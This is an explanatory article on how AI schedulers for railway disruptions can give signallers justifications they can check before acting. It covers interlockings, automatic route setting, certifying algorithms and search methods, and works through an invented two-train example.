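# Explainable AI decision support for railway signallers: justifications that can be checked before acting

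## How signallers, interlockings and schedulers share the work

Explainable AI decision support for railway signallers is software that recommends how to run trains after a disruption and gives reasons a person can examine before acting. A signaller sets routes for trains in an area and authorises movements when equipment fails. The recommendations come from a scheduler, a program that computes new routes, times and train orders after a delay or blockage. A proposal is a set of changes from the scheduler for a person to accept or reject.

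A justification is evidence for stated claims about a scheduler's proposal, and someone can check it without trusting the scheduler. This is a stricter standard than explanation, which includes any account of why the scheduler produced the proposal. What the evidence must cover depends on how people and machines already divide the work of moving trains.

### Signallers and dispatchers

A heavy train at speed may need more distance to stop than its driver can see. Railways therefore divide the line into sections, admit one train to a section at a time, and use signals to show drivers whether they may go on. Balfe (2010) describes this system in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*. For her doctorate at the University of Nottingham, she spent three years working at Network Rail, which owns and operates Britain's rail infrastructure, and made 89 visits to signal boxes.

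RailSafe's *NGE 234 Responsibilities of Signallers* (2018), an Australian network rule, makes setting routes the signaller's primary responsibility. It also requires signallers to respond to equipment failures and issue authorities to proceed. Their equipment varies widely. In Network Rail's *What's it like to be a signaller?* (2023), a signaller on the line between Hastings and Charing Cross describes pulling levers in a traditional box, where lamps light up as each train passes. She is also responsible for five level crossings, a single-line tunnel and two sidings. Signallers in newer centres control much larger areas from screens.

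Two trains are in conflict when their plans put them on the same track at the same time. Someone must then decide which goes first, which British railway staff call regulating. According to Balfe, signallers weigh each train's class, speed, stops and current delay, how soon one train could overtake the other, and whether the platform beyond is free. They also draw on their memory of what went wrong last time. Whoever causes a delay pays compensation for it, and Balfe notes that this may incline signallers towards the choice least likely to bring them blame, whether or not it is best for the network.

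A dispatcher decides train order and rerouting over a wider area than a signaller controls. In Germany, the two jobs are separate. Hebbe (2024), in *Disposition aus Betriebszentralen der DB InfraGO Fahrweg*, describes the main-line operations centre in Berlin. From there, DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, controls up to 4,000 trains a day on 4,630 kilometres of line. The centre staffs 53 signaller workplaces and 10 dispatching workplaces around the clock. The signaller (*Fahrdienstleiter*) carries out train and shunting movements and closes tracks within one district. The dispatcher (*Zugkoordinator*) deals with requests from train operators, draws up the operating programme and is responsible for the quality of decisions about train order. Dispatchers must follow written rules when making those decisions. An urgent relief train outranks every other train, and between trains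 of equal rank the faster one normally goes first.

In Britain the jobs are divided differently. Signallers regulate trains themselves, while control staff take the strategic decisions, such as cancelling a service. Golightly and Dadashi, in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, expect many signallers to take on part of the control staff's work as traffic management software improves. The same proposal about train order might therefore go to a dispatcher in Berlin and to a signaller in Britain, who have different information and different powers to act on it.

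### Routes, points and the interlocking

Points are the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. Their normal position usually leads straight ahead, and their reverse position leads to the secondary track. A crossover uses points to link two parallel tracks.

A track section is a length of track that the signalling system reports as a whole to be either occupied or clear. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) explains the two common ways of detecting a train in a section. A track circuit passes a current through the rails to a detector at the far end. A train's axles short-circuit the current, so the detector receives nothing and reports the section as occupied. An axle counter compares the number of axles that have entered the section with the number that have left. Track circuits are designed to fail safe. A broken wire or lost power supply also cuts off the current,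 so the section shows as occupied even if it is empty.

A route is a path from one signal to the next that the signalling system locks for one train. The interlocking is the machine that does the locking. It is meant to let a signal show "proceed" only when it is safe to do so, according to *Why does it fail?* (2026). Early interlockings used metal bars to block one lever while another was pulled. Relays, and later software, took over the same logic. Solid State Interlocking, one of the earliest computer-based versions, came out of a 1980s agreement between British Rail and two signalling suppliers, according to *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021).

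The signaller requests a route, and the interlocking tests whether the track sections are clear, whether the points can take up the right positions, and whether any route already set conflicts with the new one. If any test fails, the interlocking refuses the request. Otherwise, it locks the points, blocks every conflicting route and clears the signal. The interlocking releases the locks as the train moves on. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) describes a single interlocking at Braine l'Alleud, a medium-sized Belgian station, that handles 32 routes over 12 signals, 12 points and 17 track sections.

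A control table lists the conditions for each route. James and Roggenbach (2014), in *Encapsulating Formal Methods within Domain Specific Languages*, give one for a small station where a single approach track, LA1, divides at points P1 towards two platforms. Both routes require LA1, P1 and the destination platform to be clear of trains. The route into platform 1 also requires P1 to be reverse, while the route into platform 2 requires it to be normal, so the two routes cannot be set at the same time. An accompanying release table specifies when the points unlock. In this example, P1 unlocks as soon as the train has passed over it, so a second train can enter platform 2 while the first is still in platform 1.

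Working control tables have more columns. The one for Panthong station in *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (2014) also covers the signal ahead, the locking that applies once a train is approaching, and protection against vehicles running in from the side. British practice adds an overlap, a stretch of track beyond the next stop signal that must also be clear in case a train runs slightly past the signal. Anyone with the table and a view of the track can check by hand whether the interlocking would accept a given route.

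An interlocking's acceptance of a route is strong evidence that the route is safe, but it depends on the data that engineers have loaded. In *Automation in railway control*, Bickell recalls a signal at Milton Keynes that briefly turned green in 2008 with a train visible in the section ahead. The interlocking lacked some data, and the designer, the design checker and the tester had all overlooked the omission.

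The interlocking tests one route at a time, when it is requested, and contains no timetable. It will therefore accept a route that sends a train to the wrong platform or puts a slow train in front of a fast one.

### Automatic Route Setting

In normal running, much of a signaller's work is repetitive, and railways automated it early. Bickell dates the first automatic route setting on the London Underground to 1958, when a machine at Kennington began reading the timetable from holes punched in a roll of plastic. British Rail followed in the late 1980s with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a rule-based computer system that sets routes from the timetable. By 2010, ARS was in use in 11 British signalling centres.

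Balfe reconstructed how Automatic Route Setting (ARS) works. When a train enters the area, ARS reads its identity, looks up its timetable and lists the routes it will need. It then compares that list with the lists for other nearby trains and notes every possible conflict. Every ten seconds from then on, ARS checks whether the train needs a route soon, aiming to keep two green signals ahead of it. If it does, ARS takes each potentially conflicting train in turn and calculates a weighted delay for putting one or the other first. The weights depend on the trains' class and priority, how late they are and their predicted onward movements. If every comparison favours the train and its route is available, ARS requests the route from the interlocking. Otherwise it waits until the next cycle.

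ARS makes each decision only as it carries it out, so the signaller has no proposal to inspect beforehand. Signallers can query it afterwards and get replies such as "Sufficient route in advance". The weights differ from place to place, and every workstation needs its own version. When Balfe wanted to confirm her account of the logic, nobody at Network Rail knew enough to do so, and she had to ask the engineers who had designed the system, which a signaller cannot do in the middle of a shift.

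Signallers can overrule automatic route setting (ARS) in several ways. They can set a route by hand, take a single train out of ARS, or switch ARS off for part of the area. Many use a cruder method and place an electronic reminder on a signal. Reminders are meant to protect blocked track, but they also stop ARS from setting any route to or from that signal. How much signallers trust the system affects how often they step in, and Golightly and Dadashi report that some have turned such automation off where its reasons were unclear or it left too little time to intervene.

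### When a train fails

A failed train occupies its track section, and the interlocking refuses every ordinary route into that section. Other trains are still timetabled to enter it. ARS requests a route only when the route is available, so a train due into the obstructed platform waits until somebody changes its path. Balfe writes that staff call ARS "deaf and dumb" because much of what a signaller learns in a disruption arrives by voice and never reaches ARS. She judges that ARS cannot cope effectively with failures and restricted track, and the work falls back on the signaller. The supplier, by contrast, claimed that ARS could handle severely disrupted service patterns.

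In Britain the driver or the signaller is usually the first to notice a failure and reports it to the control office. Controllers send someone to inspect it and start planning a reduced service, which the signallers then put into effect. Golightly and Dadashi point out that the first stage, when staff notice and contain the failure, may last only a few minutes yet determine whether the disruption spreads. Staff coordinate mostly by telephone. They pass on parts of a plan, fill in the rest from experience, and seldom all have the same understanding of what will happen. After a major failure, they may repeat this process many times before normal service returns.

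The goal also changes during a disruption. According to Hebbe, German rules distinguish normal dispatching, where the planned programme can still run, from disruption dispatching, where it can run only with restrictions or not at all. Normal dispatching aims to keep every train to its plan or return it to plan, while disruption dispatching aims to use all remaining capacity and restore normal working as fast as possible. Right after the event, it is more pressing to keep trains full of passengers from stopping away from a platform, so a scheduler that minimises total delay could have the wrong objective for the first ten minutes.

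When a track circuit fails, an empty section shows as occupied and the interlocking blocks routes through it. The signaller then gives drivers permission by voice to pass through at very low speed. This is called degraded working, in which people follow special rules to replace some of the protection that the equipment normally gives. If a proposal sends trains through such a section, the signaller can no longer rely on the interlocking to prevent an unsafe movement there.

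### Advice, decision and refusal

Adding a scheduler to this arrangement creates three layers, in which the scheduler advises, a person decides, and the interlocking accepts or refuses each route. DB InfraGO has been piloting a system of this kind, ADA-PMB, since 2020. In *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)*, Richta (2025) describes how the system uses the timetable, the state of the track and the positions of trains to search for the plan with the smallest total delay, then translates the result into recommendations, such as having one train overtake another or change tracks. The calculation is meant to take under 60 seconds on lines with mixed traffic. The dispatcher sees the recommendation, along with the time left for contacting the signaller, and accepts or rejects it. If the dispatcher accepts, the signaller checks that the recommendation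 is safe and carries it out.

The interlocking applies the same locking whether a person or an automatic system starts setting the route, as Pachl explains.

On stretches that no dispatcher supervises, ADA-PMB sends its recommendations straight to the signaller. DB InfraGO first used it this way in a pilot that began in March 2025 on the line between Munich and Lindau. The signaller alone then has to judge both whether the train order is good and whether the movement is safe.

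In Richta's analysis of recommendations about which train should go first where lines merge around Frankfurt, staff followed 7,183 recommendations and did not follow 3,048, or roughly three in ten. The count does not separate recommendations that staff considered and rejected from those that arrived too late to use. Because ADA-PMB also supports normal dispatching, it shows that the layering works in daily service, but it is weaker evidence about disruptions, when signallers most need help.

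The signaller is still needed even though the interlocking refuses unsafe routes. A proposal may consist of a dozen route settings over twenty minutes. The interlocking could accept the first few and refuse a later one, leaving trains where the rest of the plan no longer suits them. It can also accept a route that is safe but wrong. A train sent the wrong way across a junction may need some time to get back, and it holds up other trains in the meantime.

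That last point comes from *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022), which is also the source of the idea of a checkable justification. Nine of the ten researchers who wrote it came from universities and institutes, and one from Siemens Mobility. It appeared in the proceedings of ISoLA 2022, a symposium on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as it should. The paper describes an AI scheduler that helps a signaller reroute trains around a breakdown, which it presents as a concrete example from industry. It says the scheduler's solutions should not trigger the safety systems, for example by breaking the rules of the interlocking. Where a human makes the decision, it calls explainability essential and says the scheduler should supply "a justification that can be manually checked prior to making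 a decision".

The word "manually" rules out a justification that only another large program could verify, and "prior" rules out one that arrives after the trains have moved. But the passage is only one paragraph in a research agenda, with no working scheduler and no trial with signallers. It leaves open what the justification should contain and how anyone would check it in the few minutes available.

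### An invented example

The following station, with its trains and times, is invented. It is small enough to check with a pencil.

A main line and a branch enter a station through a junction with one crossover, number 101. When 101 is set to normal, main-line trains reach platform 1 and branch trains reach platform 2. When 101 is set to reverse, main-line trains reach platform 2.

A failed train is stuck in platform 1. Two more trains are approaching, express 1A on the main line and 2B on the branch. (In British practice, a first character of 1 marks an express passenger train and 2 an ordinary one.) Both trains now need the junction and platform 2.

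| Train | Approaching on | Can enter the junction at | Needs the junction and platform 2 for | Due clear at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Main line | 10:02 | 3 minutes | 10:00 |
| 2B | Branch | 10:01 | 6 minutes | 10:07 |

"Due clear" is the time by which a train should have left the junction and its platform, according to the timetable. The scheduler proposes sending train 1A through platform 2 before train 2B.

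## What a justification must establish before the signaller acts

A signaller who accepts the proposal to send express 1A through platform 2 ahead of 2B relies on five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and a proposal can be wrong even when four of them are true.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The interlocking will accept each route at the planned time | The control-table conditions for each route, and the predicted state of track and points at that time | A program, or a person if there are only a few routes |
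| The whole plan runs without conflict or deadlock | The times at which every train enters and leaves each piece of track, and where trains wait | A program, or a person if there are only a few trains |
| The plan respects rules outside the interlocking | Restrictions on each train, current instructions, and agreements made by voice | A program for recorded restrictions, a person for the rest |
| The plan beats the alternatives on a stated objective | The objective, the alternatives and the score of each | A program for the arithmetic, a person for the choice of objective |
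| The data are still current | The time and source of each report and forecast | A program for electronic data, a person for news that arrives by voice |

### The claims applied to 1A and 2B

The interlocking should accept 1A's route at 10:02 if the junction and platform 2 are clear, crossover 101 can move to reverse and no conflicting route is in place. It should accept 2B's route at 10:05 if 1A has left and the crossover can return to normal. At 09:58 the signaller can see that platform 2 is empty, but can only predict that it will be empty again at 10:05. Evidence about any route after the first is therefore partly a forecast of where trains will be.

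Ruling out a conflict requires comparing the times at which trains use the same track. 1A occupies the junction and platform 2 from 10:02 to 10:05, and 2B occupies them from 10:05 to 10:11, so the times do not overlap. Ruling out deadlock, in which trains block one another and none can proceed, also requires evidence about where trains wait. Suppose the branch had a single track and a third train in platform 2 had to leave along it. That train could not get past 2B on the branch, and 2B could not enter the occupied platform. The interlocking might accept every route that led to this position, because it tests each route separately.

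Other rules depend on facts that the interlocking does not detect. RSSB's *General signalling regulations* (2024), a module of the British Rule Book written for signallers, has separate procedures for out-of-gauge trains, which are too large for the normal clearances, and for trains with route restrictions. A track circuit detects a train's presence but not its width, so the interlocking could accept a route into platform 2 for a train that does not fit there. A program can catch this if somebody has entered the train's dimensions and the platform's limits.

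The proposal to send 1A first causes one minute less total delay. 1A clears at 10:05, five minutes late, and 2B clears at 10:11, four minutes late, for a total of nine minutes. If 2B goes first, it clears on time at 10:07 and 1A clears at 10:10, ten minutes late. A program can do this arithmetic, but somebody has to decide whether total delay is the right measure, since sending 2B first makes only one train late instead of two.

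The one-minute advantage also depends on fresh data. If 1A is running a minute later than the scheduler assumed, both trains finish a minute later under the proposal and the total rises to 11 minutes, while the total for sending 2B first stays at 10. A justification should therefore give the age of each forecast and, ideally, the size of error that would reverse the recommendation. In this example, the recommendation reverses if 1A is running more than 30 seconds later than forecast.

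### Explaining a model and justifying a claim

A signaller deciding whether to act on a plan needs a list of when each train uses the junction, which shows whether the trains conflict there. The list doesn't explain how the scheduler works. For a scheduler that learned from past disruptions, such an explanation might be a chart showing that train 1A's lateness influenced the result most, but the chart could be entirely accurate even if the plan sent 1A into an occupied platform.

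Engineers can also verify a schedule without analysing the model behind it. In *Correctness Learning*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained an AI scheduler to assign equipment and vehicles to tasks. They verified its schedules with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, without trying to formalise how the scheduler chose them. However, they used good past schedules as their benchmark for correctness, and a new disruption may have no good precedent.

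Some accounts both explain and justify a conclusion. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a solver's proof that no solution satisfies a set of rules. Such proofs are suited to machines rather than people, because they contain long intermediate statements, some about variables that the user never defined. The method rewrites the proof as a series of steps, each combining a few of the user's own rules to reach a simple fact. It ran up to 100 times faster than building the steps from scratch.

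A signaller might ask why trains 1A and 2B cannot both be clear by 10:07. Platform 2 takes one train at a time. If 1A goes first, 2B cannot clear before 10:11, and if 2B goes first, 1A cannot clear before 10:10. The signaller can verify each step of this explanation from the train data without knowing anything about the scheduler.

### Certificates and small checkers

Computer scientists call an algorithm certifying if it returns evidence, called a certificate, with each output. In the general scheme set out in *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), the user checks, by hand or with a separate program, that the certificate proves the output correct for the input they supplied. The algorithm can be as complicated as its designers like because the user doesn't have to trust it.

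One of their examples is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that every link joins points from different groups. A station version would ask whether two platforms are enough for a day's trains. The signaller could not check a bare "yes" or "no", so the answer would need a certificate. If two platforms are enough, the certificate is a list that gives each train a platform, and the checker confirms that no two trains are in the same platform at once. If they are not enough, the certificate can be three trains that all have to be in the station at the same moment.

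McConnell and colleagues require both that the checking program be simple and that the user can easily understand why the certificate proves the answer. A certificate showing that three trains need two platforms at the same time meets the second requirement, but a file of a million logical steps does not, even if a short program can verify it.

When a checker rejects a certificate, either the plan or the certificate is faulty, and the user cannot tell which. Acceptance shows only that the plan is right for the input the checker received. If the scheduler and the checker share the same outdated forecast for 1A, the checker will approve a plan that no longer works. The checker should therefore take train positions and control tables from their original source, not from the scheduler.

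Seisenberger and colleagues propose the same division of work for verifying railway designs. A model checker is a program that searches the possible behaviours of a design, such as an interlocking, for one that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds one, it returns that behaviour as a counterexample that engineers can replay, but if it finds none, it usually returns no evidence. Its verdict alone is then a weak basis for approving a safety system, because model checkers are complicated and have had bugs.

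In certified model checking, a fast but untrusted model checker produces a certificate with each "yes" answer, and a small separate program checks the certificate. Engineers can prove mathematically that the small program is correct, which would be a major undertaking for the model checker. Researchers have done this for timed automata, which model systems whose behaviour depends on clocks. Seisenberger and colleagues say that AI-generated schedules should carry certificates too, but they describe the method as in its infancy, and how to certify programs that generate plans is still an open question.

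A checker can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated a train in a shunting yard that used AI to recognise signals in images. A small checker looked for the expected features in each detected signal and rejected every false detection, but also many correct ones. Adding the checker to a system that already had a map of signal locations cut the share of runs without a dangerous situation from 82.8% to 63.0%. In the simulation, a train could run past a signal at stop after the checker had rejected a correct detection.

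Checking a timetable is more exact than checking an image, so wrong rejections should be rarer. They would still leave a signaller less time to find another plan.

### Where checking is easier than finding

Checking that a schedule is valid can take far less computation than finding a good one. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that AI coding agents wrote for the job-shop problem, in which jobs pass through machines in a fixed order and each machine handles one job at a time, much as trains pass through track sections. The largest instances have 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, and each machine can take its 100 jobs in more orders than anyone could list. A program can check that a finished schedule is valid with only about 200,000 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbouring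 operations on a job or a machine.

The researchers verified every schedule with checkers that shared no code with the solvers, and the checkers rejected all the schedules the team had deliberately corrupted. In earlier published work on a related problem, they found two schedules that assigned tasks to machines that could not do them. The railway equivalent would be a plan that sends a train along a route it cannot use.

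Feasibility is easy to check because the plan contains the evidence. Optimality is harder to check because the claim also covers all the plans that the scheduler did not propose. Sometimes a simple lower bound is enough to prove it. In the job-shop problem, no schedule can finish before the longest job would finish if it never waited. For two of the ten largest instances, an agent-written solver matched that bound, so anyone can confirm that the schedule is optimal by adding up the length of one job. On another instance, its schedule took 525,515 time units against a bound of 522,298. That schedule is at most 0.62% longer than the best possible one (the optimality gap), but the two numbers do not show whether a better schedule exists.

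If no simple bound is tight enough, the solver has to divide all possible plans into groups and prove that no group contains a better plan than the one it proposes. For 1A and 2B, any plan with 1A first causes at least nine minutes of delay and any plan with 2B first causes at least ten, so nine is the best possible. Ten trains can pass through one junction in 3,628,800 orders. A solver can dismiss most of these in large groups, but the proof has to cover every group. McConnell and colleagues note that for some problems, a proof that no solution exists may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

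Solvers sometimes report a solution as optimal when it is not. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) ran optimisation software on a large set of benchmark problems and recorded a proof of each result. The proofs exposed nine false claims of optimality by Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, on four problems. Writing the proof added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but checking it took a median of 588% of the solving time. At that ratio, checking a schedule that took 60 seconds to compute would take almost six minutes. The researchers expect checking to become much faster.

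*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that a planning program needs only modest extra work to produce proofs of optimality that an independent party can verify. None of these tests involved trains. Until such checks can be done in the few minutes a signaller has, it is more useful to claim that the proposal beats named alternatives, or comes within a stated percentage of a bound that someone can verify.

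### Why the check has to come first

A signaller who finds a mistake after acting has fewer ways to correct it. A cleared route is hard to cancel even before the train arrives, and bringing a train back from the wrong line takes time.

The British regulations allow a signaller to return a signal to danger in an emergency, but the driver must know about it before any points in the route move. Outside an emergency, RSSB forbids replacing a cleared signal if the driver would then see an irregular sequence of signals. If the train has stopped at the signal, the signaller must first make sure the driver knows what is about to happen. Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* similarly forbid changing any part of a route until the locomotive engineer has confirmed that they can comply.

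Approach locking adds its own delay. According to RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1992), a withdrawn British standard, it prevents a change of route once the driver has seen a signal to proceed. The signal can return to danger, but the points stay locked until there is reasonable assurance that the train has stopped or already passed the signal. Many installations use a timer for this. *Quick Release of Approach Locking* (Greaves, 2005), a design proposal for the New South Wales railways, gives a time of 120 seconds. The help pages of SimSig, a signalling simulator, give times from 30 seconds for a slow shunting signal to several minutes for a fast main line.

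Suppose the signaller clears the junction for 2B, then decides that 1A should go first. 2B is standing at the signal, its driver agrees to wait, and the signaller returns the signal to danger at 10:01. With a 120-second timer, crossover 101 cannot move until 10:03. 1A then clears at 10:06 and 2B at 10:12, a total delay of 11 minutes. Letting 2B continue would have caused 10 minutes of delay, so the change adds a minute, even though sending 1A first would have been better if the signaller had chosen it from the start.

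The check also has a deadline. If it holds both trains until 10:03, the total is again 11 minutes, and the signaller would have done better to send 2B at 10:01 without checking.

### If the interlocking stops unsafe routes, why check?

This objection is partly right in normal working. A justification does not need to prove again that each movement is safe, because the interlocking tests each route when it is requested. Repeating that test by hand mainly helps the signaller foresee whether the interlocking will refuse a route partway through the plan.

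The interlocking tests only one of the five claims, and tests it late. It would accept the routes whether 1A or 2B went first, however old the forecast behind them. Its data can also be wrong, as happened at Milton Keynes. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) notes that engineers usually prepare these data by hand. Checking the loaded data against the control table could expose a mistake in the data, but not one in the table itself.

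The signaller has to judge whether the plan is worth carrying out and whether anything the interlocking does not check rules it out. When equipment has failed and the interlocking no longer protects part of the route, the signaller also has to establish that the movement is safe.

### If a program can check, why involve a person?

Programs should handle some checks without a person, such as comparing hundreds of occupation times. A signaller who repeats that comparison under pressure will lose time and make mistakes. ARS already sets routes without human approval. If every relevant fact were in the system and the railway had agreed the objective in advance, a program could approve many routine proposals by itself.

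In a disruption, some facts are not in the system. Under the British regulations, for example, if a failed train is holding level-crossing barriers down, the signaller may use a special release only after the driver has confirmed that the train will not move without the signaller's authority. A program could record that confirmation, but someone has to obtain it and decide whether it is clear enough. The same applies to a driver's estimate of when the train in platform 1 will move, which could make the proposal unnecessary.

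A person also needs to judge the objective if the railway has not decided it beforehand. For example, saving one minute of total delay may not justify making train 2B late if its passengers would miss the last connection.

Another problem is that people asked only to accept or reject a recommendation may approve whatever the system recommends. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several options. GridOptions, a tool in an electricity grid operator's control room, uses this approach. Evaluative AI could suit the choice between 1A and 2B, where each order has a real advantage, but it gives the signaller more to read.

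The program should run the checks it can complete and list the assumptions it could not test. Seisenberger and colleagues say verification tools should produce the same kind of record, including the exact claim and the assumptions behind it. For 1A and 2B, the signaller would need to confirm that the failed train will stay where it is, that the forecast for 1A is accurate to within 30 seconds, and that cutting total delay by one minute justifies making a second train late.

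## Choosing a scheduler whose proposals can be justified

A checker can test the plan to send 1A before 2B without knowing which scheduler produced it. The choice of scheduler still matters because some schedulers also prove a limit on how much better any other plan could be. Others decide one movement at a time, so there is no plan to check unless someone simulates their decisions in advance.

| Scheduler | Timed plan to check | Limit on how much better another plan could be | Reason available for putting one train first |
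|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver or tree search | Yes | Yes, from the search itself | The effect on total delay, if the solver runs again with the order reversed |
| Rule-based heuristic | Often, though some rules settle a conflict only when it arises | No | The rule that applied |
| Learned policy | Only after a simulation of its decisions | No | Descriptions of the model |
| Exact solver with learned hints | Yes | Yes, from the search itself | The same as for an exact solver |

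### The disjunctive graph

A disjunctive graph is a model of a schedule in which arrows fix the order of events and each conflict is a choice between two arrows. An event is a train entering or leaving a piece of track. In the invented station, the junction and platform 2 can count as one piece, so there are four events: 1A enters, 1A leaves, 2B enters and 2B leaves. A separate starting event stands for 10:00.

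Each arrow has a minimum time. The arrow from the start to "1A enters" has two minutes, because 1A cannot reach the junction before 10:02, and the arrow from the start to "2B enters" has one. Running-time arrows join each train's entry to its exit, with three minutes for 1A and six for 2B. An event happens as soon as the minimum time on every arrow leading to it has passed, so its time is the length of the longest path to it from the start.

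With only these arrows, 1A uses the track from 10:02 to 10:05 and 2B from 10:01 to 10:07. The times overlap, so the trains conflict. To resolve the conflict, the scheduler must add an arrow either from "1A leaves" to "2B enters" or from "2B leaves" to "1A enters". It then recalculates the longest paths.

| Arrow added | 1A on the track | 2B on the track | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10:02 to 10:05 | 10:01 to 10:07 | 5 minutes, but the trains conflict |
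| 1A before 2B | 10:02 to 10:05 | 10:05 to 10:11 | 9 minutes |
| 2B before 1A | 10:07 to 10:10 | 10:01 to 10:07 | 10 minutes |

Adding both arrows would create a loop in which each train waits for the other, so no set of times could satisfy both. Ten trains through one junction form 45 pairs, and choosing an arrow for each pair independently gives about 35 trillion combinations. All but 3,628,800 of them contain a loop.

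A finished graph is useful evidence because it is short. It contains one arrow for each conflict and one time for each event, and anyone can confirm a time by adding up the arrows that lead to it.

### How a search picks the orders

A method called branch and bound finds the best set of arrows without trying every set. It starts with no conflict resolved, which gives 1A and 2B a total delay of five minutes. This is a lower bound, because adding arrows can only make trains later. The search then splits the problem into two branches, one for each arrow, with total delays of nine and ten minutes. Neither branch has a conflict left, so nine minutes is the best possible.

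With more trains, most branches still contain conflicts and the search has to split them again. But once it has found a plan with nine minutes of delay, it can discard every plan in any branch whose lower bound is nine minutes or more.

Exact solvers usually handle the same choice as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let *y* be 1 if 1A goes first and 0 if 2B does. With times in minutes, two inequalities express the conflict:

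2B enters ≥ 1A leaves − 60 × (1 − *y*)

1A enters ≥ 2B leaves − 60 × *y*

When *y* is 1, 2B must wait for 1A, and the other inequality has no practical effect because it allows an hour's overlap. When *y* is 0, 1A must wait for 2B and the inequalities swap roles. The solver first lets *y* take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. At *y* = ½, each inequality allows 30 minutes of overlap and the total delay falls to five minutes, the same lower bound as before. The solver then forces *y* to 0 or 1 and continues as in branch and bound.

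The order in which a search explores its branches affects what it has found when time runs out. Always exploring the branch with the lowest bound takes the fewest steps to prove that a plan is the best, but produces no usable plan until it finds that one. Always going deeper into the current branch may produce a plan quickly, but is poor at proving how good that plan is.

Knutsen, Mysterud and colleagues tried a compromise in *A Novel Tree Search Strategy for Real-Time Conflict Resolution in Railways*. Their search follows the most promising choice at each conflict and adds a penalty whenever a branch departs from it. The penalty is the branch's lower bound multiplied by the number of conflicts left, so the search prefers branches where both are low.

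They tested this strategy against four others on real track and timetable data from four Norwegian lines, with 2,100 invented sets of delays. Each search could open at most 10,000 branches. Their score compares the best plan found so far with the optimal plan, averaged over the whole search. It is 0 if a search has the optimal plan from the start and 1 if it never improves on keeping the trains in timetable order. The new strategy scored between 0.059 and 0.098 on the four lines. The best of the other strategies on each line scored between 0.119 and 0.201, roughly twice as high.

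The researchers chose only cases that the lowest-bound-first search could solve by opening between 500 and 10,000 branches, so the hardest disruptions are missing. They also counted branches instead of measuring time. Their algorithm examines every open conflict before choosing one to split on, which can make each step slow, so it is unclear from the branch count whether a signaller would wait one minute or ten.

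The new strategy came within 20% of the optimal delay in nearly all cases, which the researchers could measure because they had already solved every case to optimality. In live use, the scheduler would have to estimate the gap from the lowest bound among the branches it had not yet opened. A search that prioritises completing plans may leave many low-bound branches unopened, so it could find an excellent plan without being able to prove that the plan is close to optimal. If the justification has to include an optimality gap, the railway should test how fast the gap closes as well as how fast good plans appear.

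A traceable decision process is another form of evidence. In *Self-organizing railway traffic management*, by Naldini, Oddi and colleagues (2026), each train's software identifies the other trains it might meet and uses an exact solver to draw up several small plans. The trains' software then negotiates compatible plans through repeated rounds of voting, and the control centre merges the results and repairs any remaining conflicts. In simulations of a busy line in Lombardy, this produced less delay than a leading centralised solver.

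The researchers call the method fully explainable because they can trace how and why it reached each decision. This trace would help an engineer more than a signaller, who would have to read through rounds of voting to learn why 1A went first. The merged plan is easier to check because it contains a route and a passing order for every train. However, each train's objective can give its own delay more weight than other trains' delays, for instance ten times as much, so the plan has no single objective a signaller could judge it by.

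### Rule-based heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that usually gives a good answer, but without proof of how good it is. Examples include ARS and the German rule that puts the faster of two equally ranked trains first.

Heuristics give the shortest reasons. A signaller can check "1A is an express, and expresses go first" against the rule book in a few seconds, but the check only shows that the scheduler followed the rule. Suppose 1A could not enter the junction until 10:05. Sending it first would make it eight minutes late and 2B seven minutes late, a total of 15. Sending 2B first would cause only ten minutes of delay, but the scheduler would still send 1A first and give the same reason.

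Most heuristic rules also sort conflicts by time or severity and resolve them pair by pair, as Zieger and Richta (2025) explain in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. Each solution can create a new conflict further along the line. Because the rules are designed to produce decisions that are good locally and on average, their overall performance is also hard to measure. In *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit*, Richta (2023) compares a pair-by-pair solution with one that treats all trains at once and concludes that the second is better, though a worked example cannot show how often this is the case.

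Someone could add a lower bound to a heuristic's plan afterwards. The easiest bound to compute ignores all conflicts, as branch and bound does at the start. For 1A and 2B it is five minutes, so another plan might still save up to four of the nine minutes. Finding a tighter bound means doing much of the work of an exact solver.

### Reinforcement learning in Flatland

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from the results of its actions, usually in a simulator. The policy takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. Researchers often test such policies in Flatland, an open-source railway simulator in which trains move across a grid one cell at a time.

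*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two policies. One decides whether a waiting train should enter the network now or later. Once the train is moving, the other decides at each set of points whether it should follow its planned path, take an alternative or stop. For training, a search program simulated possible futures, and the policies learned to imitate the runs of trains that reached their destinations.

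The researchers ran 50 simulations at each of five levels, from 7 trains to 80, with random breakdowns lasting 20 to 50 time steps. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, nearly twice as many as under the other methods, and on average no more than four ended in deadlock. Most of the rest never set off, because the policy held them until too little simulation time was left to finish the journey.

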